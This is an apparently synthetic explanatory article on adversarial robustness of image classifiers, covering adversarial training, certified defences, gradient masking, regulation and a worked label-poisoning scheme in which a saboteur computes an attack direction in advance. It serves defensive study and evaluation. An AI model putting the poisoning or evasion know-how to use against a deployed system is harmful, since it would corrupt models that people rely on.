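| 0.1 | 51.4% / 83.8% | 86.3% / 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% / 10.5% | 79.9% / 90.8% |
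| 0.5 | 0.0% / 0.0% | 65.4% / 87.2% |
| 1 | 0.0% / 0.0% | 36.3% / 73.6% |

For the ordinary network, even the tenth direction reached the boundary within 0.5 for every image. A linear classifier with ten classes can have at most nine such directions, because nine differences between scores determine its answer. A purely linear theory therefore can't fully describe the boundary near these images.

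Paiton and colleagues also tried random mixtures of the directions and found that the distance to the boundary grew smoothly and slowly as they added more directions. This contradicts the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. It also counts against the idea that narrow spikes around memorized wrong labels cause adversarial examples, since each spike would be such a pocket.

Adversarial training moved the decision boundary away from the images and made it flatter, both near adversarial examples and between pairs of test images. The dimpled manifold model predicts that adversarial training produces deeper dimples with sharper turns, so this measurement is evidence against that prediction. The training method affected the boundary's distance from the images and its curvature much more than the network's architecture or test accuracy did.

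Each distance is an upper bound, because a better search could find a closer boundary point. For the random mixtures, Paiton and colleagues left out boundary points with impossible pixel values. This excluded up to 60% of the mixtures for the ordinary network and probably made the boundary look closer. The 50 directions could all fit among the 98 that hold 90% of CIFAR-10's variance, so their number doesn't show that they lead away from the data.

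### Finer images and thinner classes

Raising the resolution of photographs adds directions in which they hardly vary, because neighbouring pixels become more alike. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured this by enclosing each class of images in a box aligned with the class's principal directions. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the typical side shrank from 0.45 at 32 by 32 pixels to 0.05 at 96 by 96, where 1 is the full range of a pixel. They had only 300 original photographs per class and generated about 100 altered copies of each, so some of the boxes' thinness may come from the small number of originals.

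They then trained 192 networks on three datasets at four resolutions and recorded the smallest mean squared change per pixel that makes a network misclassify 90% of the images it otherwise classifies correctly. For a classifier built on CLIP, that change fell tenfold on the seed photographs, from 1.74 to 0.17 millionths, as resolution rose from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. Making a network give a particular wrong label took only modestly more distortion than causing any error, and the extra distortion shrank as resolution rose.

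CLIP resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels, however, so its image encoder had the same number of inputs throughout. The tenfold drop can't come from the network's input dimension alone. Finer detail in the images or perturbations must have contributed, as we would expect if the weakness lies in low-variance directions. The study didn't test this directly.

### Fitted noise or leftover weights

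Interpolation theory also places the weakness in low-variance directions, but it explains the model's weight there differently. In the linear worked example, the minimum-norm interpolator has no weight outside the span of its 1,000 training inputs. Its excess weight lies along the low-variance components of those inputs, where it fits the label noise.

If training starts from random weights of length 1 instead of zero, both effects appear. The training inputs span at most 1,000 of about a million directions, so nearly all the starting weight survives. It is perpendicular to the fitted part, and the squared lengths add:

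| Labels | Squared length, start at zero | Squared length, random start |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.99 | 1.99 |
| Noisy | 11 | 12 |

The leftover weight doubles the squared length when the labels are clean, which roughly doubles the adversarial risk, but it adds less than a tenth when the labels are noisy. If the starting weights were ten times as long, they would add 100 to the squared length, far more than the noise adds.

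The two causes respond differently to changes in training:

| Change | Excess weight from fitted noise | Excess weight from the random start |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the labels | Disappears | Stays |
| Start from smaller weights | Stays | Shrinks |
| New random start, same data | Same attack works | Same attack fails |
| New data, same random start | Same attack mostly fails | Same attack works |

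Neither cause explains why attacks transfer between real networks that differ in both their training data and their random start.

In real datasets, the two causes can follow one another. CIFAR-10 has far more images than dimensions, and its faint directions have some variance, so training does eventually adjust the weights there. For a linear model trained by gradient descent on squared error, the weight along a principal direction with variance v after t steps of size η is

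w_t = w_fit + (1 − ηv)^t × (w₀ − w_fit)

where w₀ is the starting weight and w_fit is the weight that fits the training labels best. With η = 1 and v = 0.001, 90% of the initial gap remains after 100 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. Early on, the weight in a faint direction is mostly left over from the start. Later it is whatever fits the labels, including their errors, which have most influence where v is small. Stopping early keeps the noise out but leaves the starting weight in place, whereas an ℓ2 penalty reduces both.

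## What follows for using large models where errors are dangerous or attacks likely?

A model's accuracy on ordinary test data puts no limit on its error under attack. Hao and Zhang prove this for linear models. Ilyas and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network was accurate on unmodified images but misclassified every image under attack. Anyone who relies on a model that people may attack therefore has to measure both kinds of error.

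### Is anyone looking for errors?

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that adversarial perturbations take fairly little computation to find but rarely arise by chance unless they are large. In the linear worked example, the worst perturbation did about a thousand times as much harm as a random one of the same length. If no attacker is looking for errors, performance on realistically corrupted inputs is therefore a better guide than robust accuracy.

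Such damage can still cause many errors. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* tested image models on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs degraded by effects such as noise, blur and fog. A large CLIP model trained on about a billion image-text pairs had a failure rate of 7.2% at the mildest of five levels and 40.8% at the most severe. The amount of training data didn't fully determine the failure rate. Two CLIP models of the same design, each trained on about 400 million pairs from different collections, had average failure rates of 24.8% and 28.9%.

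An attacker can search for a model's errors without knowing anything about gradients, as a spammer does by rewording a message until the filter lets it through. Tests on randomly damaged inputs are a poor measure of how well a model will withstand such a search.

### Labels, early stopping and penalties

If fitting noisy labels makes networks fragile, cleaning the labels should help, though it isn't enough on its own. Sanyal and colleagues inspected by hand every training image that their adversarially trained networks misclassified, and found mislabelled images in both MNIST and CIFAR-10. A developer could find wrong labels the same way, but shouldn't simply delete every misclassified image, because some are unusual images with correct labels.

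Early stopping saves computation, but choosing when to stop by ordinary validation error may give the wrong point. In Peng and Yang's experiment on fuel economy, adversarial risk began to rise before standard risk did. The developer therefore needs to test the model on attacked validation examples during training to decide when to stop.

An ℓ2 penalty on the weights helps in linear models but does not fully protect image classifiers. Finer labels can also make a network more robust, but they require more labeling work.

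### Adversarial training and more data

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended image classifiers with AutoAttack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks from the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The first two columns of figures describe the most robust network on each benchmark.

| Dataset and budget | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary network, no attack | Average accuracy lost, same architecture |
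|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

The last column covers only networks whose exact architecture has a published accuracy without adversarial training. Bunzel also gives averages that use similar architectures where the exact one has no published figure, but these are less reliable. The best CIFAR-100 network, for example, appears 20.2 points below its match because the comparison uses the matched architecture's accuracy on CIFAR-10, an easier dataset.

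The four leading networks all use MeanSparse, a 2024 method, and Bunzel found no model on the leaderboard newer than 2024. The figures are therefore only the best on this leaderboard, and an unlisted network might do better.

On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget, the most robust network makes about 13 times as many ordinary errors as the best ordinary one, 6.4% against 0.5%. Whether that is worth accepting depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose attackers alter a share q of the inputs and the ordinary network gets all of those wrong. The two networks are equally accurate overall when

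99.5 × (1 − q) = 93.6 × (1 − q) + 75.3 × q

which gives q = 7.3%. For ImageNet, the same calculation gives 16%. If an error under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the thresholds fall to 0.8% and 1.9%. A photo-sorting program may never reach them, but a filter that criminals probe every day probably will. The calculation assumes that attackers stay within the tested budget, which nothing forces them to do.

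Adversarial training also takes far more computation than ordinary training. The usual CIFAR-10 method attacks each training image in ten steps, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this makes a training step take nine times as much computation. Their best network reached a robust accuracy of 74% after training on 300 million synthetic images, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

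In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues report that the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had risen from 44% to 71% in about six years. They also found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training, and that some of the best techniques are hard to reproduce exactly.

More data helps only if it is good enough. With Bartoldson and colleagues' worst image generator, the best way to use ten times as much computation was to train a model with about 5.4 times as many parameters on only 1.9 times as many images. With one of their better generators, it was to use 3.6 times as many parameters and 2.7 times as many images.

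### Guarantees instead of tests

A certified method calculates a radius around an input within which no perturbation can change the model's answer. Brau and colleagues stress that being robust is different from being certifiable. An adversarially trained network may be hard to fool even if nobody can prove it. For a linear classifier, the radius can be calculated exactly, but it may be tiny.

One way to get a certificate is to limit the network's Lipschitz constant L. If s₁ is the highest class score and s₂ the second highest, no ℓ2 perturbation shorter than

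(s₁ − s₂) / (√2 × L)

can change the answer, because the gap between two scores can shrink by at most √2 × L per unit of perturbation. With scores of 3 and 2 and L = 1, the guaranteed radius is 0.71.

The formula also holds for an ordinary network, but it is usually useless there. The simplest bound on L multiplies the constants of all the layers, so 20 layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of about a million and a radius close to zero. Designers of Lipschitz networks give every layer a constant of at most 1, often by using matrices that preserve the length of a vector. They also train the network to leave large gaps between the scores, since otherwise the certificates would be correct but too small to be useful.

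Randomized smoothing can certify almost any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each one and returns the most common answer. A small perturbation barely changes the distribution of the noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority. In the standard version, if the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of the copies get the winning label, the guaranteed ℓ2 radius is

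σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, the radius is about 1.16. The method estimates the true share from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. A larger radius or greater confidence requires more copies.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the current leaders for ℓ2-bounded attacks. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) compared how much computation they need on networks that label every pixel of an image. When both methods certified the same network, smoothing needed more than 1,000 noisy copies of each image to give the better guarantee, and at equal robustness the Lipschitz method was more than 2,000 times faster. But smoothing doesn't require a Lipschitz network. With an unconstrained one, it could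 do better than the Lipschitz method with as few as 120 copies, probably because such networks are more accurate to begin with.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled a Lipschitz network to two billion parameters. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and whose guaranteed radius is at least as large as the perturbation budget.

| Dataset | ℓ2 budget | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
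|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 (0.14) | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 (0.42) | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 108/255 (0.42) | 63.6% | 28.3% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 (0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Hu and colleagues trained the CIFAR networks on synthetic images as well as the original ones. Without the synthetic images, a larger network was more accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images but had lower certified accuracy at the two larger budgets. They attribute the lower certified accuracy to robust overfitting. On ImageNet, larger networks did better throughout. Certified accuracy there was 22.4% at a budget of 1, compared with 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network.

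The table's ℓ2 guarantees can't be compared directly with the ℓ∞ figures for adversarial training, because an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget can change every value at once. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, an ℓ2 guarantee of 0.42 therefore covers ℓ∞ changes of only about 2/255. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, an ℓ2 guarantee of 1 covers ℓ∞ changes of less than one step of an 8-bit pixel value.

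The closest comparison available is the ℓ2 benchmark on CIFAR-10. The best adversarially trained network has a robust accuracy of 87.3% at a budget of 0.5, while the Lipschitz network has a certified accuracy of 55.8% at a slightly smaller budget. Part of this gap may come from the measurement methods, because attacks can miss errors and certificates can underestimate the safe radius. A network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack.

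*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much higher certified accuracy for ℓ1 budgets, which limit the sum of the absolute changes to all the values. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 3, it reports 81.0%, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method it lists. The new method calculates the effect of the noise from a linear approximation of the network around each input. A gain this large needs independent confirmation, because the certified radii could be too large if the approximation fails away from the input.

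A certificate also doesn't show whether the answer is right. Brau and colleagues point out that if a model is confidently wrong about an input, the certificate only guarantees that the model will also be wrong about nearby inputs.

### How weak attacks overstate robustness

Robust accuracy counts every image on which the attack failed, and a badly designed attack can fail because it takes too few steps, starts from an unlucky point or uses the wrong objective. For adversarially trained networks, the difference between good attacks can be small. Bartoldson and colleagues found that a 40-step gradient attack gave robust accuracies only about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack.

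The error can be far larger when a defence hides the gradient, a problem called gradient masking. For example, a defence might round every pixel value before it reaches the network. A very small change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the measured gradient is zero and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. A slightly larger change can still move the pixel to the next rounded value and alter the network's answer. The network looks robust to the gradient attack but may be as fragile as before.

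Someone who tests a defence should therefore also use attacks that need no gradients, attacks computed on other networks, and attacks designed for that particular defence. If an attack without access to the weights succeeds more often than one with access, the attack with access is probably faulty. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing system, checks for large differences between the two kinds of attack. It also tests each network under several norms, and reports that this reveals failures that testing under a single norm misses.

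Tracking the loss and gradients during an attack is no substitute for measuring whether it succeeds. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded gradient attacks step by step on small networks trained to recognize clothing. Adversarially trained networks with clearly different robust accuracies had similar loss curves and similarly stable gradients. The number of attack steps before a network made an error distinguished them better.

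### Sabotage through the training labels

If fitting wrong labels makes a model fragile, an attacker could insert wrong labels on purpose. Sanyal and colleagues' theorem indicates how few might be enough. In the earlier example with 1,000 clusters, about 11,500 randomly placed wrong labels were needed to get one into every cluster. An attacker who chooses which examples to mislabel needs only 1,000, one per cluster. A model that fits them can still classify almost every ordinary test input correctly.

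This attack works only if the perturbation budget is large enough to reach across a cluster, and the distances in standard image datasets are too large for that. The long-range effect in linear models doesn't have this limit. In the worked example with 1,000 training examples, suppose all the labels start out clean and a saboteur changes 100 of them by 1 each, half upwards and half downwards. The standard risk rises from about 0.0001 to 0.0003, which few people would notice. But the squared length of the interpolator's weight vector rises from about 1 to 11, and a perturbation of length 0.3 can now shift any prediction by about 1.0.

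The saboteur doesn't need to see the trained model. The added weights are approximately the sum of the 100 altered inputs' faint parts, each multiplied by the change to its label, so the saboteur can calculate the attack direction in advance. An attack in that direction gives a shift of about 0.95, nearly as much as the best possible attack.

It is less certain that this would work on a large network. In Sanyal and colleagues' MNIST experiment, random labels raised error under attack, as a saboteur would want, but the researchers didn't choose the labels to do the most harm. A developer who takes labels from outsiders can guard against both random and deliberately harmful labels by measuring error under attack before and after adding each batch of data.

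### Large vision and language models

Most of the measured progress has been on small photographs and networks trained for one task. Adversarial training multiplies the computation needed for each training step, which is a much greater obstacle for a model that already takes a great deal of computation to train. Bartoldson and colleagues mention that some researchers doubt whether making such models robust is practical at all.

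Certificates are no easier to obtain. Large language models and many vision models use attention layers, which multiply parts of the input by one another. Such a product can change faster and faster as the inputs grow, just as the slope of x² grows with x, so a standard attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have designed substitutes with finite constants, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer (the usual type of network with attention layers) certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

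A guarantee against small changes would not cover most attacks on language models, because an attacker can usually add as much visible text as the system accepts. Adversarial training helped in Howe and colleagues' experiments, but attackers could keep pace by increasing their computation by a smaller proportion than defenders did.

### Legal and technical standards

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Separate provisions require providers to make their systems as resilient as possible to errors and faults and, where appropriate, to take measures against manipulated training data and adversarial examples. The article mentions adversarial examples by name but sets no minimum robust accuracy or perturbation budget, so a provider has to justify its own choice of each.

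The EU has postponed these duties. According to a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a voluntary guide that classifies attacks and gives developers and regulators common terms. Evasion means altering the input to a finished model, and poisoning means tampering with its training. An attacker can combine the two by inserting wrong labels into the training data to make later adversarial examples easier to create. A developer who assesses evasion and poisoning separately could miss this attack.

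### What doesn't depend on the cause

Label cleaning, finer labels and smaller starting weights help only to the extent that the explanations behind them are right. Adversarial training directly reduces the error on attacked inputs, and a certificate guarantees a limit on how much the output can change. A developer can use either without knowing why the original network was fragile.

Robustness also has to be measured again after every round of training. Robust overfitting can lower it even within a single training run, so a result from one version of a model may not hold for the next.

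A second network is a poor safeguard for the first if both learned from similar data, because attacks on one often transfer to the other. Where an error would be dangerous, the safeguard should rely on different evidence, such as radar readings alongside camera images, and the system should be able to stop safely when the two conflict.
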